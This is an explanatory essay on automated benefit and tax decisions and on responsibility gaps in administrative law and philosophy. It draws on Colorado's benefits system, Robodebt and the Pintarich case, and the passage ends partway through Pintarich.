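Citron asks what procedure these designers must follow when they make their choices. American administrative law has one procedure for individual decisions and another for general rules. An agency that decides about one person must give that person notice and a hearing. An agency that makes a rule for many people must usually publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them. The Supreme Court drew this line in two tax cases, in 1908 and 1915, and the right to comment came to substitute for millions of individual hearings. An automated benefits system both makes rules and decides cases, and Citron argues that it does so without the safeguards of either procedure.

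Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which determined who received Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and other help. State programmers wrote the tables of rules, and a private contractor, EDS, built the engine that applied them. According to Citron, programmers put over 900 incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007. She bases this figure on release notes that recorded corrections to the tables and on a review by the consultancy Deloitte, which counted 175 distinct defects in the Medicaid table in 2005.

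The system wrongly denied some benefits and wrongly granted others. One rule denied Medicaid to women with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law contained. Another denied it to pregnant women, and a third gave food stamps to students who did not work the required 20 hours a week. The state auditor found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications and 41% of a sample of Medicaid cases. Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the system's results, but this did not stop the errors. Many caseworkers learned to enter fictitious data to get round them, and the state published 5,943 pages of instructions for such workarounds.

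To show why the lack of procedure matters, Citron imagines a 60-year-old woman who loses her apartment, stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Her caseworker enters this into the system, which also requires the worker to record whether she is a "beggar", and the system classifies her as not homeless. The worker may have misunderstood the stay with the sister, a wrong rule may exclude anyone who has stayed with relatives, or the "beggar" answer may have counted against her, although neither federal nor state policy calls for that question. The woman needs a hearing if the facts were wrong, and she should have had a chance to comment if someone made a new rule. She cannot tell which happened, because the system kept no record of the facts and rules behind each result.

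Citron argues that a programmer's mistake can count as a rule even if nobody meant to make one, because courts look at what agencies do. A federal appeals court once held that an agency had adopted a rule because it had followed a supposedly non-binding policy statement in about 292 of 300 cases, and a program applies its tables in every case. She also argues that courts should not defer to a reading that exists only in code, since Congress gave programmers no power to make policy and they typically leave no reasons that could persuade a judge. In practice, such readings get more deference than formal rules do, because they are hard to find and people trust computers.

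Most of the Colorado errors were plain mistakes rather than interpretations. Nobody could defend the limits on cancer patients, for example, as a reading of federal law. Citron accepts the distinction and would have programmers simply fix such mistakes, keeping public comment for coded readings that amount to new rules. Colorado is therefore strong evidence that a program can depart from the law for years, but weaker evidence that programmers choose among defensible readings. The "beggar" question comes closest to showing such a choice. Citron asked the state for the decision tables and the programmers' notes, but received only the list of corrections, and could not establish whether a programmer or an official had come up with the question.

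### Why careful programmers would not be enough

Better programmers might have left Colorado with fewer wrong rules, but Pilving and Mikiver's argument would apply even if there had been none. They claim that applying law is not a purely logical operation. Some provisions do have the form "if this, then that", but others set a goal, as when Estonia's Planning Act requires planners to balance and integrate interests. Even sorting a thing into a legal category takes judgement. An official who asks whether an object is a "building" has to consider whether the legislature wanted the rule to cover it. An official may also face something the legislature never thought of, such as a new scheme for avoiding border tax, and must decide whether it is permissible planning or abuse. Pilving and Mikiver defend this vagueness because people need to be able to argue about the law to reach fair decisions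 in particular cases.

Coding the law therefore only moves interpretation to the stage when the system is built or trained. Pilving and Mikiver object that the people concerned have no effective chance to take part at either stage, and that the authority presumably has none either, because the technology is so complex. Had Lind been deciding, Marta could have told her that friends also make hospital trips together. Instead, an analyst settled on 12 months at a meeting to which Marta was not invited, probably before she had a lodger.

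Pilving and Mikiver also consider whether a system could learn what the legislature wants, as another system learns to recognise pictures of cats. They think it could not, because an official must weigh not only past decisions but also a law's history, its purpose, its place among other laws and the effects of the decision. Courts and society keep changing what the words mean, and the software of 2020 could not follow those changes by itself. Language models that read legal texts when a decision is made complicate this part of the argument.

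Discretion is harder still, and a formula does not help much. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy proposed one for weighing two principles, i and j:

Wᵢⱼ = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

I is how seriously a decision would harm the principle, W on the right-hand side is the principle's general importance, and R is the probability of the harm. If the result is above 1, principle i takes priority. Pilving and Mikiver apply the formula to a fish factory infected with a dangerous bacterium, where i is public health and j is the freedom to do business. Suppose an official rates the harm to health at 4, its probability at 0.6 and the harm to the business at 2. Closure would certainly bankrupt the factory, so that probability is 1, and both principles have the same importance. The result is 2.4 / 2 = 1.2, and the factory closes. If a colleague, thinking of the many workers, rates the harm to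 the business at 3, the result is 0.8 and the factory stays open. A computer can do the division, but the officials disagree only about whether to enter 2 or 3.

Pilving and Mikiver also worry about who builds the software. They expect that states will probably leave most development to private companies, which could come to control the content of decisions or put profit ahead of quality, and they want Estonia to examine whether its procurement law can prevent this. They also suspect that an expensive system could obstruct later changes in the law. A little American evidence supports this suspicion. Citron cites a legal aid worker's account that IT specialists in Massachusetts talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been costly to automate. She also thinks giving power to programmers is worse than giving it to other contractors, such as hospital doctors who interpret Medicaid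 rules, because the doctors at least know something about the subject.

*Addressing Disconnection*, by Huggins, shows that an Australian authority cannot ask a court to confirm its reading of a statute before launching a program. Australian courts have the final word on what a statute means and do not defer to an agency's view, so a coded rule should match the reading a court would give. But since 1921 the High Court has held that federal courts may rule only when someone's immediate right, duty or liability is at stake. A court can therefore consider a misreading only after the program has started applying it. Robodebt, the Australian scheme for recovering welfare payments, ran for more than three years on an unlawful method of calculating income. British courts are more flexible and sometimes declare what the law is in advance. Even a correctly coded rule must be updated when the statute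 changes, and Huggins notes that between 2013 and 2017 the Australian Parliament amended the Social Security Act about once a month.

### Guidelines also decide in advance

One can object that this compares software with an official who hardly exists. Bing describes Norwegian offices in which most of the staff were not fully trained lawyers and worked from loose-leaf collections of statutes, regulations and circulars, the last of which gave step-by-step instructions and typical examples. Faced with a difficult question, these officials studied the circular more closely, while a lawyer would look in many places, including textbooks and foreign law. In such an office, a ministry lawyer would have fixed the meaning of "household" long before Marta applied, and she would have had no say then either.

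This objection refutes the idea that computers took interpretation away from a conversation between citizen and official. Schartum points out two remaining differences. Agencies usually write circulars after they have met the problems, and coded rules before. Officials can also follow or ignore a circular, whereas a program always applies its rules. Pilving and Mikiver put the second difference in legal terms, writing that internal guidelines are allowed but officials must keep the right and the duty to depart from them in unusual cases. With the 12-month rule in a circular, Lind could look at Piotr's separate shelf in the fridge and decide that his case was different. But Bing's picture of people poring over the circular suggests that officials don't depart from it very often.

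Defenders of automation can also argue that code has an advantage over many separate officials, because an agency can publish it, test it and correct it for everyone at once. Schartum distinguishes three ways to publish. An agency can describe the main legal choices in ordinary language, which anyone can read but which is less precise than the program. It can release the semi-formal specifications the programmers worked from, which are accurate but long and mainly useful to experts. Or it can release the code itself, which is complete but readable by very few people. Agencies may also refuse, as Texas did when it rejected a request for the data model of its benefits system on the ground that source code was not public information. The state's attorney general agreed.

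Citron wants independent policy experts to write hypothetical cases with expected results, and agencies to test their systems on them before launch and after every policy change. Ruth would make a good test case, because someone at the agency would have to write down whether she is homeless and would then be answerable for that decision. Pilving and Mikiver reply that no set of tests can cover every real situation, and that at some point the costs of testing would outweigh the benefits. That is true of unusual cases, but pregnant women on Medicaid are not unusual, and EDS had not tested the Colorado system for policy mistakes at all.

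The Colorado record gives some support to the claim about correction. Because the rules were in tables, there is a dated list of hundreds of errors and their repairs, which nobody could compile for the habits of caseworkers in 64 counties. But the state took about two years to repair the rule on cancer patients, even though newspapers had reported the problem. The system also could not list the people it had found ineligible or cut off, so repairs helped later applicants but the state had no easy way to find those it had already turned away.

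Schartum would change the legal status of the coded rules. An agency could publish them as its interpretation and let courts review them, but he fears that complaints from even a small percentage of taxpayers would cancel the savings. Parliament could settle the technical questions itself when it passes the Act, or authorise the agency to issue the coded rules as binding regulations, within limits and after consultation. Affected groups could then object, for instance, that the population register is too out of date to show who lives where, and a ministry would make the final decision. Marta would know whom to ask about the 12-month rule. But a binding regulation is harder to challenge than an interpretation. She would have to show that the rule itself was unlawful, because arguing that she and Piotr are not a household would no longer be enough.

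## The philosophical dispute over responsibility gaps, from 2004

If the coded rules were published, Marta would know whom to ask about the 12-month rule, but that person might have a good excuse and so not deserve to answer for it. Philosophers have argued about such excuses since 2004, when Andreas Matthias, who worked at the computing centre of the University of Kassel in Germany, published *The responsibility gap*. His examples were lifts, robots and a Mars vehicle, but much of the later writing on automated decisions starts from his argument or from an objection to it.

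### Control and knowledge

Matthias starts from the premise that we can justly hold a person responsible only if she knew the particular facts surrounding her action and could freely choose among alternatives in light of them. For ordinary machines, we can use this condition to decide whom to hold responsible. The manufacturer hands over control of the machine by letting the buyer know, in a manual or by common understanding, what it will do. Someone who lights a candle in the normal way and burns down his house is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because buyers don't expect candles to explode.

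Some accidents have always been nobody's fault. For example, a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with a 20-minute signal delay, may lose it in a hole. We don't blame her, and society shares the loss.

Matthias argues that learning machines make such cases common. He imagines a lift in an office tower that adapts to traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. The manufacturer also could not have removed the error beforehand, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Nobody had enough control to meet the condition. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or face harm for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

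In his view, conventional programs create no responsibility gap. A person can inspect and change every statement, so every error is the programmer's. Expert systems give the programmer slightly less control, but people can still check and correct the stored rules. On this account, there is no gap for the 12-month rule or for the 900 wrong rules in Colorado.

The system that gave Marta a score of 0.69 is closer to the lift, since nobody chose its weights. But the office trained it once, on its own files, and could have tested it on a few hundred lodgers before using it. Matthias rejects human checking as a solution, but his reason does not apply here. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, where no pathologist is available to check it, whereas the benefit office employs Lind. He also concedes that a manufacturer who sells learning lifts without warning of the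 danger may be responsible for doing so. An agency that starts using a scoring system seems to be in much the same position.

Matthias argues in a footnote that a statistic about the reliability of lifts guarantees nothing in a single case, so it does not help to decide who is responsible when a lift fails. The same argument can be used against an agency that makes the common defence that its system is right in, say, 97% of cases.

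### Four gaps instead of one

Matthias was mostly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that "responsibility" covers at least four things, and that people can lose each for different reasons. They also hold that bureaucracies and companies can create gaps with quite simple technology, so learning machines are not the only cause. The last column below applies their division to Marta's case.

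| Gap | What is missing | If the program misreads "household" |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame because of what they intended, knew or controlled | Depends on the software: an analyst may have been careless with a written rule, but nobody may deserve blame for a learned weight |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | Lind cannot tell Marta, or a colleague, why a lodger counts |
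| Public accountability | Public agents who can explain and justify their conduct to a forum that may question and judge them | No official can defend the reading to Marta, a court or parliament |
| Active responsibility | People who see, and are able and willing to meet, their duty to prevent harm | Nobody on the project team thought it was their job to ask about lodgers |

A wrong reading of a statute mainly creates the public accountability gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace this gap to the shift of power from caseworkers to IT experts and data analysts that Bovens and Zouridis described. Besides the familiar problem of outside contractors, they point out that the public can rarely examine the work of software engineers even inside the authority, and that agencies now share so much data that a citizen may not find out who introduced a mistake.

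The active responsibility gap arises earlier, during planning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's example is a manager in an IT company who sincerely believes that her products benefit the public and that limiting their side effects is not her job. An analyst who thinks of the 12-month rule as a data specification would be a similar case, and nobody would notice the gap until a claimant complained.

The culpability gap is the one most philosophers discuss, but it is the least certain to arise here, because with a written rule there is usually somebody who could have known better. If a careful lawyer chose a reasonable reading and a court later rejected it, nobody deserves blame, but the office still has to explain why it chose that reading. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn for similar reasons against "legal solutionism", the hope that new liability rules will close all the gaps at once.

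### Gaps and flights

When an official says that the system decided, there may be a responsibility gap or a flight from responsibility. In a gap, nobody is responsible, because nobody had the knowledge, control or role that would make it fair to demand an answer from them. In a flight, someone is responsible but evades it. Marta gets no answer in either case, so she cannot tell which one she faces, but the remedies differ. To close a gap, someone has to acquire the missing knowledge, control or role, whereas insisting on an answer may be enough to stop a flight.

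Earlier writers on computing suspected that most apparent responsibility gaps were cases of people evading responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, John Ladd wrote in 1989 that it is an illusion to think we have abdicated our decisions to computers. Both he and Helen Nissenbaum recommended presuming that someone is responsible, and Nissenbaum would give up that presumption only after careful consideration showed that a malfunction was no one's fault. Ladd added that one person's responsibility does not exclude another's. Under this presumption, an agency that says nobody is responsible for an automated system's reading of the law has to show that it looked for someone who was.

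A person can fail to give an acceptable reason for a decision without evading the question. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp describe a public servant who uses software to rate job applicants. Her managers push her to use it, she has little time, and nobody has taught her that it is unsuitable for some posts. When a rejected applicant asks for her reasons, she replies truthfully that the rating seemed the fairest method available to her. Loi and Spielkamp think that no reasonable person should accept this answer, but that blaming or punishing her would not achieve accountability.

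Loi and Spielkamp connect the three phenomena illustrated by Lind's story to different parts of accountability. Distributed responsibility makes it hard to tell whom to ask, while induced acceptance and acceptance through ignorance mean that the person one finds cannot give a satisfactory answer. If the public may question only the user of the software, and not her boss or the developer, it gets formal answers with little substance. They maintain that people who delegate to software remain responsible, because delegating is their own act.

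If Lind honestly tells Marta that she doesn't know why lodgers count, she is not fleeing responsibility. She starts to flee it if she could look up the rule, or pass the objection to someone who can change it, but says "the system decided" instead. The head of the agency has much less of an excuse, because he approved the program, can order his staff to produce the rule and can have it changed. He can therefore be fleeing responsibility when Lind, saying the same thing about the same decision, is not.

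### Committees, deans and missiles

Part of this distinction can be proved mathematically. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) represents a decision procedure as a tree in which the participants act at each branching point and every path ends in Yes or No. A participant is responsible for an outcome if, at some point on the path to it, she had a strategy that would have guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever the others did. The procedure has a gap if it can end in an outcome for which no participant is responsible.

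Their first example is the launch of American Minuteman missiles. The president must authorise it, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. If the missiles fly, all three are responsible, because each could have stopped the launch. If they don't fly, nobody is responsible in this sense, because none of the three alone could have guaranteed a launch.

Naumov and Tao prove that, when everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure is free of gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which every path includes a point where one person could have secured either outcome alone. They illustrate this with a dean who may decide a question himself or pass it to a committee of three that votes by paper ballot. No committee member could have guaranteed either result, so none is individually responsible. The dean is responsible for every result, including the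 committee's, because he could have decided the matter himself.

The head of a benefit agency could face the dean's situation when deciding whether lodgers count as household members. If he hands the question to a committee because the answer will be unpopular, he is trying to escape responsibility, and he fails. But there is a real responsibility gap if the statute lets only the committee decide.

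Lind's "approve" button is a harder case. She can approve or refuse, so she is responsible for whether the payments stop, but she may not be responsible for misreading the law. Naumov and Tao discuss a game in which Alice holds a short and a long straw and Bob draws one. Bob could have drawn the other straw, but he did not know which was which, so it seems wrong to hold him responsible for the length. Lind is in Bob's position if the screen shows her a result but gives her no way to judge the legal reading behind it. The theorem is less tidy when participants lack information, because the procedures without gaps then fall strictly between two variants of elected dictatorship.

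The definition is narrow because it counts people as responsible only if they could have prevented the outcome alone. If three committee members all vote for an unlawful rule, none of them is responsible under this definition, which few citizens would accept. The theorem is therefore better evidence against bosses who delegate than for committees.

### Denying the gap

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap. His argument, as the legal philosopher John Danaher summarises it in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), is that a person is responsible for what a machine did if we can trace the machine's action back to them. If we cannot trace it to anyone, nobody is a fitting target for blame, and it is a mistake to demand one.

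The first half of the argument fits the 12-month rule well. The rule can be traced to an analyst and whoever approved his work, but not to Lind, who did neither. The second half is harder to apply to public power. The executive on the 34th floor may have to accept that nobody was at fault. But Marta is asking what entitles the office to stop her money, and she may ask that whether or not anyone was at fault.

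Tigard also suggests that some machines might properly bear some kinds of responsibility. In a benefit office, that would give the agency an excuse to avoid responsibility. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that a system that explains its results afterwards may already look like something people can blame, and that this can hide its developers' role.

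Peter Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), puts the burden of proof on the pessimists to say more exactly when gaps occur, and then why anyone should be concerned about them. Marc Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies that nobody can consistently believe in responsibility gaps and be indifferent to them, just as there cannot be calamities that bother no one. This is mainly an argument about words, and it does not show that any gap exists. Gaps in benefit offices would be a concern, though, because a reading of the law that nobody has to defend is then applied to the next lodger.

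Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They argue that some harms are blameless and that we can indirectly blame designers, manufacturers or regulators for the rest. They think the real problem is that people may build unacceptably risky machines. Their view is fair to Lind and directs attention to those who allowed the office to use the program. As a theory of blame, it offers little guidance on who owes Marta an explanation.

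The basic concept was still in dispute in 2025. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls it defective and proposes splitting it into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments", terms that recall Matthias's conditions of knowledge and control. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person has pressed a button. One day the robots find a part missing and redesign the car. Calderonio holds that the robots decided nothing, since they only executed a program that allowed for such changes, but he admits that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button fully responsible. Lind's "approve" is a similar start button, because she sets the decision in motion but the interpretation of the law in it comes from elsewhere.

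### Volunteering to answer

Perhaps someone can volunteer to take responsibility when nobody otherwise qualifies as responsible. Before Champagne's reply to Königs, he and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility for autonomous weapons. Lima and colleagues note that some makers of self-driving cars have promised something similar for accidents.

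In 2022, Maximilian Kiener developed the idea that people can close responsibility gaps at will, much as a patient can make an operation permissible by consenting to it. He assumes for the sake of argument that some systems do open such gaps. He rejects the version in which a commander accepts blame and punishment in advance for whatever a weapon may do. In his view, people can instead make themselves answerable to those the system has harmed, even after the harm has happened.

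This works badly for an official in Lind's position. She could tell Marta, "I will answer for this," but she would then have to defend a reading she did not choose and cannot change, without knowing the reasons for it. She also might not really be volunteering, since an employer that can require her to use the program can probably require her to sign for it and accept the blame.

The proposal suits the head of the agency better. He could sign the 12-month rule, have someone write down the reasons for it, and commit to answering objections. This would close the gap left when the analyst moved to another job. It would not stop an official from evading responsibility, because an official who wants to do that will not volunteer.

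### Gaps worth having

Danaher accepts that machines create responsibility gaps and argues that we should sometimes welcome them. Some choices are tragic because two obligations conflict, neither outweighs the other, and whoever chooses is left with a moral stain. His example is a doctor who can save only one of two patients. People cope with such choices by persuading themselves that there was no conflict, by passing the choice to someone else, or by making it and bearing the psychological burden. Each way has drawbacks. Delegating to a machine can be less harmful than delegating to another person because no one else then carries the burden, but only if we leave the gap open.

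Danaher does not claim that every gap is good, and he warns that some designs make tragic choices worse. His argument could cover some uses of discretion. Suppose Lind has a hardship fund with money for one more grant, and two equally desperate applicants. If a program picks one, it spares her a painful choice, and neither applicant is obviously more entitled to her reasons.

Whether Piotr belongs to Marta's household is a difficult question but not a tragic one, because the office doesn't have to betray one obligation to meet another. It has to work out what the statute means, and a court can rule that it got this wrong. Thinking about that question is part of an official's job, even if she feels relieved when she doesn't have to.

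### Algorithms as judges

Most of these arguments would apply equally to a car or a weapon. The philosopher John Tasioulas asks what is lost when the task is applying law. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, he considers the bold proposal that programs should replace appeal judges. He tests it against the value that seems most favourable to it, the rule of law in a thin sense, which requires clear, public and stable rules that officials follow.

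Supporters of the proposal have strong evidence that human judges are inconsistent. Tasioulas reports a study of American asylum cases in which one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%, although cases were assigned to judges at random. A program with unchanged code treats identical cases identically. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, holds that "what matters is the result, not the process", and would in principle accept a program as a judge if its written opinions persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as human judges' opinions did.

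Tasioulas replies that the rule of law exists mainly to respect people's capacity to weigh reasons and act on them, so it matters how a decision is reached. His first concern is explanation. Researchers found that a system trained to tell wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the picture, so it was often right for a bad reason. A legal program could likewise reach lawful results for bad reasons. It could also produce a good justification afterwards that had played no part in the result, which Tasioulas calls a kind of fool's gold.

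His second concern is answerability. A judge commits herself to following the law and to a particular decision as the one the law requires, and she can stand behind it when the losing party objects. A program cannot make such commitments. Tasioulas grants that people answer for choosing the program, its design and its training data. He writes that the problem is less a responsibility gap than the absence of a certain kind of responsibility, the direct and personal kind owed to the individual in the case. The third value is reciprocity, in which citizens and officials reason about the same rules and recognise each other as doing so.

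This describes Marta's situation better than most of the general theories do. The head of the agency may answer to all claimants for adopting the program, but nobody answers to Marta for the decision about her. The University of Tartu's law faculty raised much the same objection to the Estonian bill in 2026. Keeping Lind at her desk does not solve the problem either. Tasioulas borrows Plato's contrast between the doctor who explains the treatment to his patient and the slave doctor who prescribes from habit and explains nothing. An official who reads a result off a screen resembles the slave doctor.

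Tasioulas compares programs with ideal judges, and one can object that real judges may also be opaque and may rationalise their decisions after the fact. He answers that a human judge could at least live up to the ideal. He also accepts that gains in accuracy and speed may outweigh the loss, depending on the field of law. Benefit offices decide small claims in bulk, and some claimants would probably give up a personal answer to get a correct payment a month earlier. The trade makes less sense if the program misreads the law, because claimants then get neither a personal answer nor a correct payment.

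### Being judged by someone who could be in your place

In 2019, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson gave another reason for having human judges, which they call role-reversibility. A judge is subject to the same law as the defendant and might have been the one in the dock. Because she knows this, she can respect the gravity of the decision for the person affected, and both of them can see the decision as a constraint that the community has placed on itself. Lind may well be a pensioner one day, with a spare room and a friend who needs somewhere to live, but a program will never be a pensioner or a defendant.

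Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, doubt that the mere possibility of swapping places achieves this. A country might pick its rulers by lot in childhood and give them wide powers for life. Anyone could have been a ruler, yet nobody would call the decisions democratic. In practice, judges and administrators hold their posts for many years and make decisions about people much less fortunate than themselves. If role-reversibility is the test, much human administration fails it too.

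Sparks and Jayaram go further and argue that automation can make people freer. They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that a person is unfree if she depends on someone else's arbitrary will, as a slave does even when the master is kind. Laws reduce this dependence, but officials who apply vague laws bring some of it back. A police officer who may search anyone under "reasonable suspicion" has power over the people he meets, whether or not he abuses it. A program has no will, so a claimant's fate does not depend on its mood or on whether she was polite. Marta would see the appeal of this argument, because she needs Lind to take a generous view of two hospital trips.

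One objection is that the program carries out the will of whoever designed it. Sparks and Jayaram reply that the designer still decides in general and in advance, and cannot single anyone out. They add that, for a system to really promote freedom, the people's representatives or their delegates should introduce it, citizens should be able to contest its decisions, and it should give weight only to factors that everyone can accept. The 12-month rule fails at least the first of these conditions if an analyst chose it because the register happened to hold addresses. A binding regulation like the one Schartum proposes would come closer to meeting them. Their argument also depends on rules being able to "apply themselves". This is roughly true of a rule about a child's age, but not of one about a "household", because whoever decides what that word means takes over the official's power.

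Sparks and Jayaram concede to the other side that citizens can blame and resent an official, and that the official can feel it, which gives the ruled a little power over those who rule them. Nobody can sensibly resent a program. The people behind it are harder to reach, and the further a designer is from the decision, the more easily he can say that he could not foresee the consequences. Sparks and Jayaram think this will sometimes be true and sometimes a poor excuse. For the 12-month rule it would be a poor excuse, because anyone who has rented out a room could have foreseen a case like Piotr's.

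## Five cases in which nobody answered for an automated decision

In 2014, Australian government lawyers advised that a planned way of calculating welfare debts might be unlawful. The government built a program to do it anyway and used it for about four years.

### Robodebt: a year's pay in 26 equal slices

Australia's Social Security Act 1991 ties income support to what a person earns in each fortnight, so that someone who earns nothing in one fortnight gets help in that fortnight. Recipients report their earnings to Centrelink, the benefits service of the Department of Human Services. Employers report earnings to the tax office, often as one total for the whole year.

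From 2015 the department matched the two sets of figures by computer. If they differed and the recipient did not explain why, the system divided the employer's total evenly over the fortnights and treated the result as the recipient's income for each one. The public called the scheme Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined how it came about.

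Suppose a shop worker earns 26,000 dollars in the first 13 fortnights of the year, or 2,000 a fortnight. Then she loses her job and claims benefits for the last 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The system divides 26,000 by 26 and records an income of 1,000 dollars for every fortnight of the year, including the 13 in which she reported nothing. If her benefit was 500 dollars a fortnight, and an income of 1,000 would have cancelled it, the system calculates a debt of 13 × 500 = 6,500 dollars. A 10% penalty brings this to 7,150 dollars, although she owes nothing.

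She might even have helped create the debt. According to the commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the first letter asked people to check the employer's name and the total. Many confirmed the total because it was right for the year, and nobody warned them that the system would then average it.

Averaging is harmless for someone with a steady wage, and the department had used it before, usually with the recipient's agreement or other evidence that the income was regular. Compliance officers used to review about 20,000 files a year, contacting the recipient and, if necessary, the employer. The new plan called for 866,857 reviews covering three past tax years, with gross savings of 1.1 billion dollars. That many reviews were possible only if officers were not involved. The department deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters.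 Recipients had to disprove debts up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

The legal interpretation behind the scheme came from the department's compliance branch. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), a June 2014 minute asserted that legislation was "not a barrier" because section 1068-G8 of the Act allowed averaging. The commission called this a complete misunderstanding, since the section allows a form of averaging only in specified circumstances. The two officials most closely involved were not lawyers, and the commission found no evidence that they knew then that the method was unlawful.

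In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with it. In the same year, the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with those staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95% differed.

The department kept averaging in its proposal but removed the word. In January 2015 Mark Withnell, a general manager there, deleted the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from a draft brief to ministers, along with the statement that new legislation was needed. Social Services had the warning about legislation restored, and the minister, Scott Morrison, signed that version in February. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee a month later omitted both the warning and the word "averaging", and stated that the way income was assessed would not change. For the proposal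 to be lawful, Parliament would have had to change retrospectively the basis on which people had already been paid.

Officials gave several explanations, few of which involved a computer. In public they repeated that averaging was a "last resort" and that nothing had changed. Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services, told the commission that her failure to correct the Cabinet paper was an oversight. The commission found this extraordinary for someone so experienced and concluded that she had knowingly stayed silent. Morrison testified that officials had described averaging to him as an established practice, but the commission rejected this as untrue. In 2018 the chief counsel, Annette Musolino, assured a new head of department that a decision-maker may rely on the best available evidence. Even the best available evidence, however, may not be enough to prove a debt.

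Lower-level Centrelink staff used the computer as an excuse. When one family queried a series of debt-recovery calls, staff first suggested that the calls were a scam, then said that the computer was making them and that nobody could override it.

The error could have come out in 2017. That March the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, held that averaging alone was not enough evidence for a debt. The department neither appealed nor applied the ruling to anyone else. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, was also looking into the scheme. Social Services first withheld the 2014 legal advice from him, then sent it with the false explanation that Human Services had since adjusted the process. The Ombudsman relied heavily on the department's assurance that the scheme met the legal requirements, and both departments then quoted his report in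 their defence. Averaging ended only after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, wrote in September 2019 that it did not comply with the Act.

*Submission* (2022), by AUSCL, a society for computers and law, and the UNSW Allens Hub, a university research centre, argues that Robodebt shows the dangers of badly designed automation, not of automation as such. It drafts the letter that recipients should have got, which sets out the tax office's figure, the benefits paid and the assumption that income was the same throughout. The shop worker would have seen the mistake at once. The submission is less convincing where it suggests that testing would ideally have led the administrators to correct the method before launch, because they already had the 95% result from a 2014 test and went ahead.

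### What happened to the money and the officials

The government has accepted liability on a large scale. It cancelled the debts based on averaging and refunded what it had collected. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* puts the number of people repaid at around 400,000. A class action settled in 2020 added 112 million dollars in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another 475 million, subject to court approval.

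Holding officials answerable took longer and achieved less. By June 2024 the Public Service Commission had found four serving and three former officials in breach of their duties, according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*. The available sanctions ranged from reprimands and fines to demotion. When the process closed in September 2024, the total found in breach was twelve, including Campbell. She had already left the public service, so these sanctions could no longer apply to her. The royal commission had recommended changing the law so that former agency heads could face a disciplinary declaration.

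The royal commission had also referred six people, in a sealed chapter, to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. That body decided in April 2024 not to investigate, because the royal commission had already explored the matter. After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a former High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, decided that the cases should be investigated.

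*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on that investigation, came out in March after 35 days of private hearings. It found that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers in 2015, and that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary there, had done so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct: Campbell, Musolino, Morrison and Catherine Halbert of Social Services. Nobody will be prosecuted over the referrals. The commission thought it could not prove offences beyond reasonable doubt, partly because people's admissions to it were not admissible in a criminal trial.

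Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, took the report as vindicating him, including his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. The two inquiries do disagree about him, but corrupt conduct is a narrow legal category, and finding that four people did not engage in it does not settle how well they did their jobs. The government then said it would table the sealed chapter, and Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* reported its release.

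This case doesn't look much like the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because the people who chose the rule had both knowledge and control. The rule was one line of arithmetic. Other people told them it was probably unlawful, and a few of them hid the warning. They could have answered for the rule, but they evaded responsibility.

### Pintarich: the letter that was not a decision

Mr Pintarich owed the Australian tax office more than a million dollars, part of it interest. In December 2014, the year before Robodebt began, the office mistakenly sent him a letter accepting a lump sum of about 839,000 dollars, which according to the letter included the interest. He paid on time, but the office later told him that he still owed more interest.

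The law gave the Commissioner of Taxation a power to waive such interest in whole or in part, which is a matter of discretion rather than interpretation. An official had produced the letter, which looked like an exercise of that power, by keying some details into a template for bulk letters. The official had not seen the text before it went out and had never considered whether to waive anything. The tax office said that the letter had been sent in error and that nobody had made a decision.

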